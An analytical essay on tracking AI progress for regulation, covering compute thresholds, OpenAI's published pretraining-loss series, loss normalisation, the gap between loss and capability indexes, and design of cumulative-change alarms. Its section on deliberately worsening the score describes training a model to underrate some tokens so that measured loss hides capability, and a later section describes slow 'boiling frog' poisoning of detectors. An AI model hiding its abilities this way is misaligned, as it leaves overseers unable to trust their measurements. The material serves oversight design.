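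Compute does have one advantage over test scores, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer testing, and said that regulators should update the threshold and add other measures. That advice still holds, but the threshold has to be low enough to catch the models that matter, and for Claude in 2026 a threshold of 10^26 was too high. Stating the threshold in effective compute, as some developers' testing triggers do, would correct for better methods, but it would also make the rule depend on an efficiency estimate that only the developer can calculate and that varies with the choice of curve.

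Regulators can also consider more than the size of a single training run. A set of California recommendations from November 2026 proposed independent testing through all stages of training and a power to cap the use of AI to build its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues for restricting the compute that companies use for research, including compute for the many small experiments that limits on individual models would not cover. In one model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so halving a company's research compute would slow its software progress by about 27%.

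## Prediction loss on a fixed body of text

Prediction loss can be used to express an improvement in methods as an equivalent amount of compute, but a developer can also track the loss itself. The developer keeps one body of text out of training, has every new model predict it, and records the average error. The developer doesn't have to write harder tasks as the models improve.

This test measures the base model, the network that comes out of pretraining. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the network learns to predict text. Later stages turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks.

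### Loss, perplexity and compression

Language models process text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. At every point in a text, the model gives a probability to each token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation: take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average over the whole text. The result is the loss, also known as log-perplexity. Here it is for a text of four tokens:

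| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Second | 80% | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Third | 10% | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| Fourth | 90% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Average | | 0.83 | 1.20 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or 2.3 in this example. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. The loss rises sharply when the model gives a very low probability to the token that actually appears. If it had given the third token a probability of 0.1% instead of 10%, the average loss would be 1.98.

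The last column uses base-2 logarithms and shows the text's compressed size in bits. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the link, which depends on arithmetic coding. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible token a slice as wide as its probability. The sender keeps the slice for the actual token, then divides it in the same way for the next token, and so on. After four tokens, the remaining slice is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.036, wide. Identifying a slice that narrow takes about 4.8 bits, the sum of the last column, though in practice it can take up to a couple more. A receiver with the same model can retrace the steps and recover the text. Without any model, picking four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would take about 66 bits.

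So a better predictor is a better compressor. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most other techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data. The idea is that predicting a text well requires some grasp of whatever produced it. For example, if a program's documentation gives the result of 17 × 23, a model that can't multiply might assign equal probability to all 900 three-digit numbers and need 9.8 bits to encode the answer, while a model that can multiply needs almost none.

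Loss has some clear advantages over a benchmark. FrontierMath Tier 4 graded a model pass or fail on 48 problems, but loss measures how well a model predicts every token in a text, so it can register an improvement long before the model can finish a task that it used to fail. Loss also doesn't depend on an answer key, which could contain errors. A company can test its models on private text without sending that text to anyone. According to Weights & Biases, which makes software for AI developers, OpenAI preferred its own unpublished code to public benchmarks when it trained GPT-4.5 because of contamination.

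OpenAI has tracked loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), but it has used internal code as the test text only from GPT-3.5 onwards. Even this series has therefore changed its baseline, and GPT-3 isn't on the current scale.

### What OpenAI published

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 to the models of that autumn, measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. Pachocki wrote that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. The table includes the figures from that post that overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists, and a loss for GPT-4o that The Rupture Brief reports. The last column is the geometric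 mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 40% |
| A model that produced groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

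Between GPT-4 and a model that settles open problems, the per-token probability of the real text rises only from 40% to 47%, but the gain compounds with every token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a loss that is lower by 0.15 per token makes the real text e^15, or about three million, times as probable.

The loss fell very unevenly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for the unusually large GPT-4.5. It began to fall again with GPT-5.3, in February 2026.

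METR fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At the new pace, a base model would get from a loss of 0.76 to the middle of Pachocki's window in about five months, instead of the three years it would take at the old pace.

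The factor of 7.1 is less precise than the two decimal places in the table might suggest. METR later put it at roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A wide range is expected because the old pace is so small that slight changes in it greatly change the ratio. If the new pace is 0.156, an old pace of 0.039 gives a factor of four and an old pace of 0.016 gives a factor of ten, a difference of only 0.023 a year. The new pace is also based on less than a year of models.

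### Loss per token and loss per byte

A loss per token also depends on how a model cuts up the text. Longer tokens mean fewer predictions, each of which is harder. Suppose two models with different tokenizers (the programs that do the cutting) read the same million bytes of code:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bytes per token | 3 | 4 |
| Tokens in the text | 333,000 | 250,000 |
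| Loss per byte | 0.200 | 0.175 |
| Size of the text after compression | 36,000 bytes | 32,000 bytes |

Model A can have a lower loss per token than Model B and still be the worse predictor of the same text, if its tokens are shorter. Dividing each model's loss per token by its average number of bytes per token corrects for the difference in token length.

The problem arises in practice because Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warned on the day of OpenAI's post that a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look further along than they are. Several people at OpenAI quickly replied that adjusting for this is not hard, which is true provided that both models read the same text.

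Developers have not yet measured loss on a shared dataset. On 4 December, Kaplan replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but it was measured on Anthropic's own code. Repetitive code is easier to predict than dense code, so the two companies' figures would not be comparable even per byte. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a reasonable third party could make a shared dataset fairly easily. Writing or collecting the text would probably be easy, but it would be harder to keep it out of everyone's training data for ten years while every developer runs its base models on it. The third party could use fresh text each year, but would then have to run some older base models on the new text to link the years together, as with any other rebasing.

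Mowshowitz doesn't think comparisons between companies are urgent, since tracking each company's own models over time is more informative at first. But a company can also change its tokenizer, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the published series may not correct for this.

OpenAI may well have corrected for the new tokenizer, but if it didn't, the missing correction could account for some of the flat stretch. Suppose the new tokenizer made tokens 5% longer on OpenAI's code (an invented figure). GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be 0.861 in GPT-4's tokens, so OpenAI would have made progress that the chart doesn't show. Spread over the years from GPT-3.5 to early 2026, this extra fall of 0.043 would raise the old pace from 0.022 to about 0.035 a year. The acceleration in February 2026 would still be there, but it would shrink from a factor of seven to about four.

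### Whether the acceleration is real

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI says it has only a small amount of held-out text.

A small sample is unlikely to produce such a break by chance. Suppose the sample has 100,000 tokens, and two models' losses on a single token typically differ by 1. The error in the difference between their averages would then be about 1/√100,000, or 0.003. Tokens in the same file aren't independent, so the true error would be larger, perhaps by several times, but still well below the 0.15 fall since GPT-4.

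Bias is a more serious worry. Ord objects that OpenAI measured loss on code, and developers have been training recent models on more code. A model trained on more code and less prose will get better at predicting code even if it's no better overall. The chart would then make a change in training data look like a gain in general intelligence.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* partly answers this. Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web pages and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three kinds of text rose and fell together, and each predicted a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) about equally well. This makes it less likely that code is a badly misleading sample. It doesn't rule out that OpenAI in particular changed its training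 mix in early 2026, but OpenAI could settle this by scoring the same 13 models on ordinary prose.

If the acceleration is real, there is a fairly good mundane explanation for it, given by gw, a user of the forum LessWrong, in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before it produced a base model codenamed Spud, around March 2026. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The base model of GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which is enough time for another very large training run. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it had accumulated. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

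If the backlog theory is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. If OpenAI is instead finding better methods at a lastingly faster rate, the loss should keep falling quickly. Anthropic's curve already provides some evidence. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly, and that part of the contrast may come from OpenAI's loss being fairly flat beforehand while Anthropic's kept falling. That fits gw's account well, because a company that had never stalled would have less catching up to do. But if Anthropic also sped up, OpenAI's backlog can't be the whole explanation.

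Knowing how much compute went into each model would also help. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis instead of dates. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones, OpenAI just used more compute, but if they lie below it, the methods improved.

### Why the capability indexes show no break

The trends in the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, did not change slope in February 2026. This is odd if loss measures general capability, which both indexes are also supposed to measure.

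METR proposed an explanation, as a hypothesis, in a research note on 5 December. The loss measures how well a model predicts each token. But models also differ in how well they use many tokens, for instance to work through a problem before answering, and progress at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. The ECI and the MCI let models use as much output as needed, within limits, so they reflect both kinds of progress. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from longer reasoning in 2025 and mostly from better base models in 2026, the total could rise steadily. In an invented example, reasoning adds 12 points and the base model adds 2 in the first year, then 4 and 10 in the second, for a total of 14 points each year.

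The public record fits this. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat for the first 15 months of that period.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers teach models to reason at length mainly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. Kaplan objects to using loss on its own mainly because loss doesn't depend on this stage at all. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capability but barely changed loss.

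The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI models with almost the same loss. The Rupture Brief gives Kaplan's figures for GPT-4o and o1, and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives those for GPT-4o and o3. The AECI is Anthropic's version of the ECI. The last column has Epoch's public scores for comparison.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
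| o1 (December 2024) | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 (April 2025) | roughly the same | 149 | 147.1 |

In less than a year, OpenAI's models gained about 20 points on each index, as much as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A chart of the loss would not have shown this gain. The two indexes agree to within 2 points on each model, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's private tests.

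A model with a lower loss can have a lower score. GPT-4.5 had a better base model than o3, but its ECI is only 137.6, about 9 points below o3's. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, by Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, but an ECI of 158.7. The 21-point difference must come almost entirely from OpenAI's work after pretraining, including teaching the later model to reason and use tools.

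Letting a model reason during the loss test wouldn't help either. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that step-by-step reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. This makes sense, because most tokens in a program or an article aren't answers to puzzles. For example, a model can't work out by reasoning which of two equally good names a programmer gave to a variable.

Ivanov tried to measure how much progress does not show up in the loss. He fitted a formula that predicts a reasoning model's ECI from its release date and its base model's loss, which fitted well (R² = 0.90). At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress (52%, interval 35% to 75%) happened without any improvement in loss.

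At that rate, models with the same loss would gain about 21 points in three years. Ivanov cautions that the figure may not carry over to the leading closed models. Developers of open models can also train them on the output of stronger closed ones, which would raise their scores at a fixed loss, an effect that doesn't apply at the frontier. But OpenAI's record from GPT-4o to o3 is more extreme than Ivanov's average, so an estimate of half isn't absurdly high.

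Loss is therefore a good measure of one component of AI progress. A developer that wants to track overall progress also needs a second series that captures gains made after pretraining, such as an index score or a time horizon. With both, a jump in only one series gives the developer some idea of where the progress came from.

### The unknown floor

Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code. Some of what programmers write is arbitrary, and no amount of intelligence would predict it. Here is the drop from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.76 with three possible floors:

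| Floor | Removable loss before | Removable loss after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.904 | 0.76 | 16% |
| 0.50 | 0.404 | 0.26 | 36% |
| 0.65 | 0.254 | 0.11 | 57% |

With the highest of these floors, more than half of the avoidable error is already gone. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would cover the remaining 0.11 in about eight months, and after that the curve would have to flatten however much the models improved. With a floor of 0.50, it would take 20 months. Loss can therefore saturate too, because equal improvements in the models produce smaller and smaller changes in it. A harder text would help only if the models' current loss on it were further above its floor.

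An unknown floor matters less for an alarm. A developer can tell that a model has reached a loss of 0.70 without knowing whether 0.65 or 0.50 is possible, although an alarm set below the floor would never go off.

### From a loss to a list of abilities

The abilities of a model with a loss of 0.70 are harder to predict. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but writes that he doesn't know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear where on OpenAI's axis.

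In the multiplication example, suppose one token in 10,000 requires multiplication, and learning to multiply cuts the loss on those tokens from 6.8 to nearly zero. The average loss falls by only 0.0007. Slightly better predictions of where programmers put line breaks could lower it by more. Two models with the same loss may therefore have quite different abilities, and a very important ability may appear with hardly any change in the average.

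Loss can help predict a model's general strength. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool and says developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Ivanov's formula also predicts ECI scores well once it includes the release date. But someone who wants to know whether a model can design a virus or run a research project still has to test it. The mark of 0.76 for new mathematics is a single observation that one company made after the fact, and better post-training may let the next model reach that level of mathematics at a higher loss.

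Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, are not very concerned about either the floor or the missing list of abilities. Both problems are about when to apply a limit on loss, and they think there are already enough reasons to slow AI down. That answer is coherent for someone who shares their view of the risks, but it doesn't help a forecaster who wants to know what a given fall in loss means.

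### Making the score worse on purpose

If rules came to depend on loss, developers would have a reason to make their models look worse than they are. The usual worry about benchmarks is the opposite, that scores are too high, because developers normally want their models to look good.

Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur in the text, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Yet such a model could surely be extremely capable. They expect anyone to notice this trick, but they also expect subtler versions of it.

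For example, a developer could train its model to underrate 1% of tokens, giving each about 1/55 (e^−4) of the probability it otherwise would. This would add 4 to the loss on those tokens and 0.04 to the average, so a model with a true loss of 0.76 would score 0.80. At the 2026 pace, that would hide three months of progress. If the tokens are unimportant, the model may be almost as useful as before.

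An auditor with access to the losses on individual tokens could probably find this, since a capable model would predict a few easy ones strangely badly. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors also read the training code and data, and give the model some extra training to bring out any ability the developer has hidden. In the example, a little training on normal text should quickly correct the low probabilities the model gives those tokens. Davidmanheim accepted in the discussion of his post that sabotaging the loss on a particular dataset is fairly trivial, but thought that most other plausible measures would be easier to game than a base model's loss.

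Honest changes to training could be harder to deal with than sabotage. Larsen and colleagues ask what should happen if a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps in the middle of a text. Such a model might be worse at predicting the next token but better at everything people want from it. Its loss would go up, an auditor would find nothing hidden, and the new figure would no longer mean the same thing as the old ones.

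## How a cumulative-change alarm works

A developer who tracks a loss, a time horizon or an index score still has to decide how much change should prompt action. The developer can decide this in advance by setting an alarm, which specifies a measure, a comparison point, a limit and, ideally, a response. A cumulative-change alarm compares the measure with its value on a fixed date and fires when the total change since then passes the limit, however small each step was.

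### Four rules and one series

Suppose the best model scores 100 on a linked index on the day the alarm starts, and each later release adds 3 points. Here is how four kinds of rule would respond:

| Rule | Example | When it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Change since the last model | 5 points above the previous release | never |
| Level reached | a score of 120 | seventh release |
| Total change since a fixed date | 10 points above the starting score | fourth release |
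| Change in the rate of progress | this year's gain is twice last year's | never |

Ten releases, each adding 3 points, raise the index from 100 to 130. A rule that triggers on a 5-point jump would miss this rise because each step is too small, and a rule that triggers on a change in the rate of progress would miss it because the rate is constant.

If the starting score is 100 and the scale never changes, an alarm set at a level of 110 is the same rule as one set at a total rise of 10 points. A level makes sense if someone has worked out what a model with that score can do. A total makes sense if nobody has, but people made their plans or ran their safety tests on the starting date and want to know when these are out of date. A total also still works after some changes to the scale. For example, if the publisher adds 50 to every score, a level set on the old scale is wrong, but the rise between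 any two scores is unchanged.

### Running sums

A fifth rule lies between the step and the total. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for checking factory output, and it goes by the name CUSUM, for cumulative sum. After each release, the evaluator updates a running sum S:

S = max(0, S + change − 2)

The alarm subtracts 2 points from each release's gain as an allowance for ordinary change and adds the excess to a running total, S. If S starts at 0 and each release gains 3 points, S rises by 1 each time. With a limit of 5, the alarm fires at the fifth release.

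The allowance keeps random ups and downs from adding up to an alarm, but it can also hide real progress. If each release adds 1.5 points, S never rises above zero, while an alarm set at 10 points of total change since the fixed date goes off at the seventh release. S also falls when scores are flat. If the changes are 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 and 3, the total reaches 12 and passes the 10-point limit, but S goes 1, 2, 3, 1, 0, 1. The two flat releases bring S back to zero even though the score is still 9 points above where it started.

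With an allowance per release, the alarm can also miss progress made in small releases. Suppose the allowance is 2 points per release and models improve by 12 points a year. Four releases of 3 points each raise S by 4 over the year, but twelve releases of 1 point each leave it at zero. An allowance of 8 points a year would treat both cases the same. With no allowance and a series of record scores, which can never fall, CUSUM equals the total change since the fixed date.

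### The rules on real scores

Epoch AI published a dated table of scores on its capabilities index (ECI) for models released up to December 2025, so we can test the rules on real data. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023. Twelve records later, in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, 28 points higher.

| Rule | First fires with | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points since GPT-4 | o1-mini | September 2024 |
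| 5 points above the previous record | o1 | December 2024 |
| A level of 140 | o1 | December 2024 |
| Running sum of 5, with an allowance of 2 per record | o1 | December 2024 |

Three of the rules fire together because o1 was a big jump, of 5.9 points. The step rule can therefore catch a large jump, but it never fires again, because the six records after o1 added 11.7 points in steps of at most 3.7. A second alarm set at 20 points above GPT-4 would have gone off with o3 in April 2025.

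The fixed-date rule also has a weakness, because an error in the starting score stays in every later comparison. Epoch's range for GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7. If the true score was at the top of that range, models did not pass the 10-point mark until April 2025, seven months later. This probably overstates the problem, since errors in different models' scores are partly correlated. A good baseline is a model that many people have tested on many things.

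### Moving baselines in disease surveillance

Health departments have long used such rules to spot outbreaks in daily counts of patients. One widely used set of formulas, the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), compares each count with the recent past. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* describes the three main formulas. C1 takes the mean and standard deviation of the previous seven counts and fires if the new count is more than three standard deviations above the mean. C2 does the same but skips the two counts just before the new one. C3 adds up how far the C2 value (the number of standard deviations above the mean) exceeded 1 on each of the last three days, and fires if the sum is above 2.

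Suppose cases rise by 10 a day, from 10 to 70 over a week, and reach 80 today. The week's mean is 40 and its standard deviation is 21.6. Today's count is 40 above the mean, so C1 is 40/21.6, or 1.85. A steeper straight-line rise increases the gap and the standard deviation in the same proportion, so C1 is always 1.85 and C2 is always 2.78. Both must reach 3 to fire, so cases could climb at a steady rate from 10 a day to 1,000 without setting off either. C3 comes to 5.3 and fires, because it sums over several days.

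Exponential growth is easier to catch. Without random variation, C1 fires if cases grow by about 40% a day, while C2's two-day gap lowers the required growth rate to about 3%. But the best ECI score has risen roughly linearly since 2024, and both rules miss linear growth.

*Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods* (Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee, 2008) tested the three EARS formulas against a CUSUM that adds up the errors of a model predicting each day's count. The CUSUM did significantly better in every scenario, whether the ordinary level of disease was high or low, and with or without seasonal cycles. Using more past data also helped in *Can long-term historical data from electronic medical records improve surveillance for epidemics*, where a method that used long-term history found simulated outbreaks sooner than EARS at any false-alarm rate below 10%, with a larger advantage below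 2%.

The evidence on CUSUM methods is mixed. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus*, a study from Western Australia, found that the moving-window rules were quicker than CUSUM for outbreaks that either method caught within a week, though overall timeliness did not differ significantly. *Detection of influenza-like illness aberrations by directly monitoring Pearson residuals* found that CUSUM methods very often missed an epidemic when the signal was weak.

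A moving baseline also has an advantage in disease surveillance. *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* points out that a recent baseline comes from the same season as the count it is compared with, so an ordinary winter does not look like an epidemic. AI capability has no seasonal cycle to remove, and a moving baseline would instead remove the cumulative change that the alarm is meant to detect.

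### Slow attacks on network alarms

Security researchers have shown that an attacker can quickly distort a moving baseline. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that learns the main patterns of traffic on a computer network and flags whatever doesn't fit. It relearns these patterns every week from the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything it flagged. Their simulated attacker adds a little junk traffic along one route, increases it every week, and then floods that route. They called this a Boiling Frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog in slowly heated water.

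When the attacker had not prepared, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. When the attacker had raised traffic on the route by 5% a week for three weeks, it missed half of them. At 15% a week it missed more than 70%. The detector at first rejected much of the traffic added in the faster attack, but after about a month it rejected only around 5%, no more than in the slow attacks. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe the detector as "gradually acclimated".

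These figures come from artificial traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real data, but it varied so much from week to week that the detector didn't work reliably on it even without an attacker. They also built a detector that relies on medians instead of variances, and poisoning had little effect on it.

Other detectors are harder to fool. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested the same attack on a detector that is repeatedly retrained on an industrial sensor's signal. Small attacks worked, but larger ones always set off an alert, either on the doctored signal or on a clean sample of normal data kept for checking. The clean sample is a fixed baseline. It exposes the attack because a detector that has learned to accept the doctored signal starts to flag normal data.

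Detection also depends on the drift's speed. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), every detector's chance of catching a drift rose along an S-curve as the drift got faster, so slow drifts mostly went undetected. Fast drifts were not always caught in time either. In one simulation, the control system collapsed within 25 steps, before any detector had fired.

A moving baseline hides a slow rise even when nobody intends it to, and AI developers mostly don't release models in small steps to evade anyone. But once a rule places burdens on a 5-point jump, a developer with a 6-point improvement has a reason to release it in two halves, although splitting it doesn't change the total improvement since a fixed date.

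### False alarms and delay

Raising the limit reduces false alarms but also delays real ones. Suppose the alarm should fire at a total gain of 10 points, and the estimate of a model's gain has a standard error of 2 points. With the limit at 10, a model whose true gain is only 7 sets off the alarm 6.7% of the time. With a limit of 12, that falls to 0.6%, but a model improving by 15 points a year takes about seven weeks longer to reach the limit.

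The lower limit causes too many false alarms when many models are released. If ten models have a true gain of 7 and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one sets off the alarm is 50% with a limit of 10 and 6% with a limit of 12. Any rule based on the best score so far has this problem, because the best score is usually inflated by luck.

The delay added by reducing false alarms also varies. In the study of medical records, lowering the false-alarm rate by a given amount added more delay when the rate was already low. In the influenza study, a stricter threshold cut false alarms from about 3.6% to 1.1% but caused a long delay when the signal was weak.

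Another remedy is to require confirmation. *Outbreak detection and evaluation of a school-based influenza-like-illness syndromic surveillance* describes a system in Tianjin, China, that confirmed an outbreak only after two C3 alarms in a row. An AI index could similarly wait until a second model exceeds the limit, or until the first exceeds it again when retested. Retesting is usually faster, because the next model may be months away.

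Cumulative change is at least easy to see through the noise. The difference between two scores has about the same error whether the models are one release apart or ten. In the worked series, with an error of 2 points, one step of 3 is hard to tell from luck, while the total of 30 is fifteen times the error. (Linking errors would add to this if the tests changed along the way.)

### Alarms for a faster pace

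Some people worry less about the total than about a sudden acceleration, for instance if AI systems begin to automate AI research. Ho and colleagues tested whether their method of joining benchmarks could detect one. They generated artificial scores for several hundred models, each tested on a quarter of 30 benchmarks, and doubled the rate of progress at a set date. Then they fitted the capability scale, drew a trend line with one bend, and counted a detection if the line was steep enough after the bend.

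With moderate noise, the doubling was detected within two to three months. Noise affected detection time most, and raising it from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did.

The method's main problem is false alarms. When nothing had changed, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the set-up. If 10 of 100 periods contained a real acceleration and the method caught all 10, it would also raise about 34 false alarms, so only 23% of its alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend it as a prompt for further investigation. They suggest that sequential testing methods, which include CUSUM, might do better.

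On real scores, they found a bend in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. Their rule required a factor of 2, so it did not fire. Epoch AI's later analysis, which includes the dated table, put the bend at 8 April 2024 and the speed-up at a factor of 1.85, from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. But the 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date, so it was still unclear whether the pace had doubled, even with data up to twenty months after the bend.

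Real accelerations may also lack a clear bend, as Epoch AI notes in its summary of the method. A rule that compares each half-year's pace with that of the half-year before can miss a gradual acceleration because its baseline slides. If the pace increases by 10% every half-year, the rule will never detect a doubling, although the pace doubles in under four years. A rule about speed therefore needs a fixed reference speed, just as a rule about capability needs a fixed reference score.

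The broadest test so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It used four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly over the next six months.

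Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit the data best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on working this way. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so any acceleration would be hard to detect.

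Epoch cautions that the three measures showing acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, fields that developers have targeted and in which software can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

An alarm that goes off only when progress accelerates can miss a large cumulative change, and it would have missed the one on WeirdML. *WeirdML time horizons* reports that the length of task the best model could do on this benchmark grew from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These lengths are rough because they are human completion times estimated by language models. The 95-fold increase followed a steady exponential, with a doubling time of just under five months.

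An alarm with a fixed limit on total change goes off sooner when progress accelerates, although it doesn't detect acceleration itself. At 15 points a year, an alarm with a 10-point limit goes off eight months after the starting date. If the pace doubles on the first day, it goes off after four months.

### An alarm that is certain to fire

If capability keeps growing, an alarm that measures change from a fixed date will eventually go off at any limit, so critics can fairly question what people learn from it. With the ECI rising by about 15 points a year, an alarm set at 30 points would go off after about two years, and a calendar reminder could do the same job. People may also dismiss an alarm they were expecting.

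A review scheduled by date is a worse substitute for the alarm than it seems, because nobody knows the pace of progress in advance. A 30-point gain takes 43 months at Epoch's slower rate of 8.3 points a year, 23 months at 15.5 points a year, and about a year at twice that. A review scheduled two years ahead would come after a gain of about 17 points at the slowest of these rates and 62 at the fastest. Even if the alarm itself is uninformative, its date shows how fast scores rose.

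An alarm can also be useful when everyone expects it to go off. A car will reach 10,000 miles if its owner keeps driving, and garages still set service intervals in miles. These intervals are useful because everybody knows what happens at the service.

The car comparison also supports the critics' point that the response to an alarm has to be decided beforehand, with a person responsible for it and a deadline. A mileage at which the owner only promises to think about the car would be worthless. Similarly, if a group agrees only to take a 30-point rise seriously, it will have to decide what that means when the alarm fires. By then its members will be used to the new models and will have products and budgets that depend on continuing.

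Agreeing on a response to the alarm years ahead is hard, since nobody knows what the models will be able to do. A promise to stop development at 30 points may look absurd by then, and people would drop it. A promise to repeat every safety test from the starting date, with harder versions of those that have saturated, would still make sense. It commits people to running the tests but lets them decide later how to act on the results. This is a weaker commitment than a limit on development, but it is much more likely to still be in place when it is needed.

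### After the alarm

In a factory, the CUSUM counter can be set back to zero after an alarm because a mechanic adjusts the machine and its output returns to the target. That reason for resetting doesn't apply to AI, because capability doesn't go back to where it was.

Two evaluators track the earlier series with an alarm limit of 10 points. One resets the counter after each alarm, while the other keeps the original zero and uses marks set in advance at 10, 20 and 30 points.

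| Release | Total since the start | Counter with resets | Counter with fixed marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 12, fires | 12, fires |
| 7 | 21 | 9 | 21, fires |
| 8 | 24 | 12, fires | 24 |
| 10 | 30 | 6 | 30, fires |
| 12 | 36 | 12, fires | 36 |

The first evaluator gets three alarms, each showing a rise of 12 points. If reviewers ask only whether the models have become much more dangerous since the last review, they can answer "somewhat" every time. This works like the step rule with bigger steps. The second evaluator's alarms show total rises of 12, 21 and 30 points, so the response can grow with the total.

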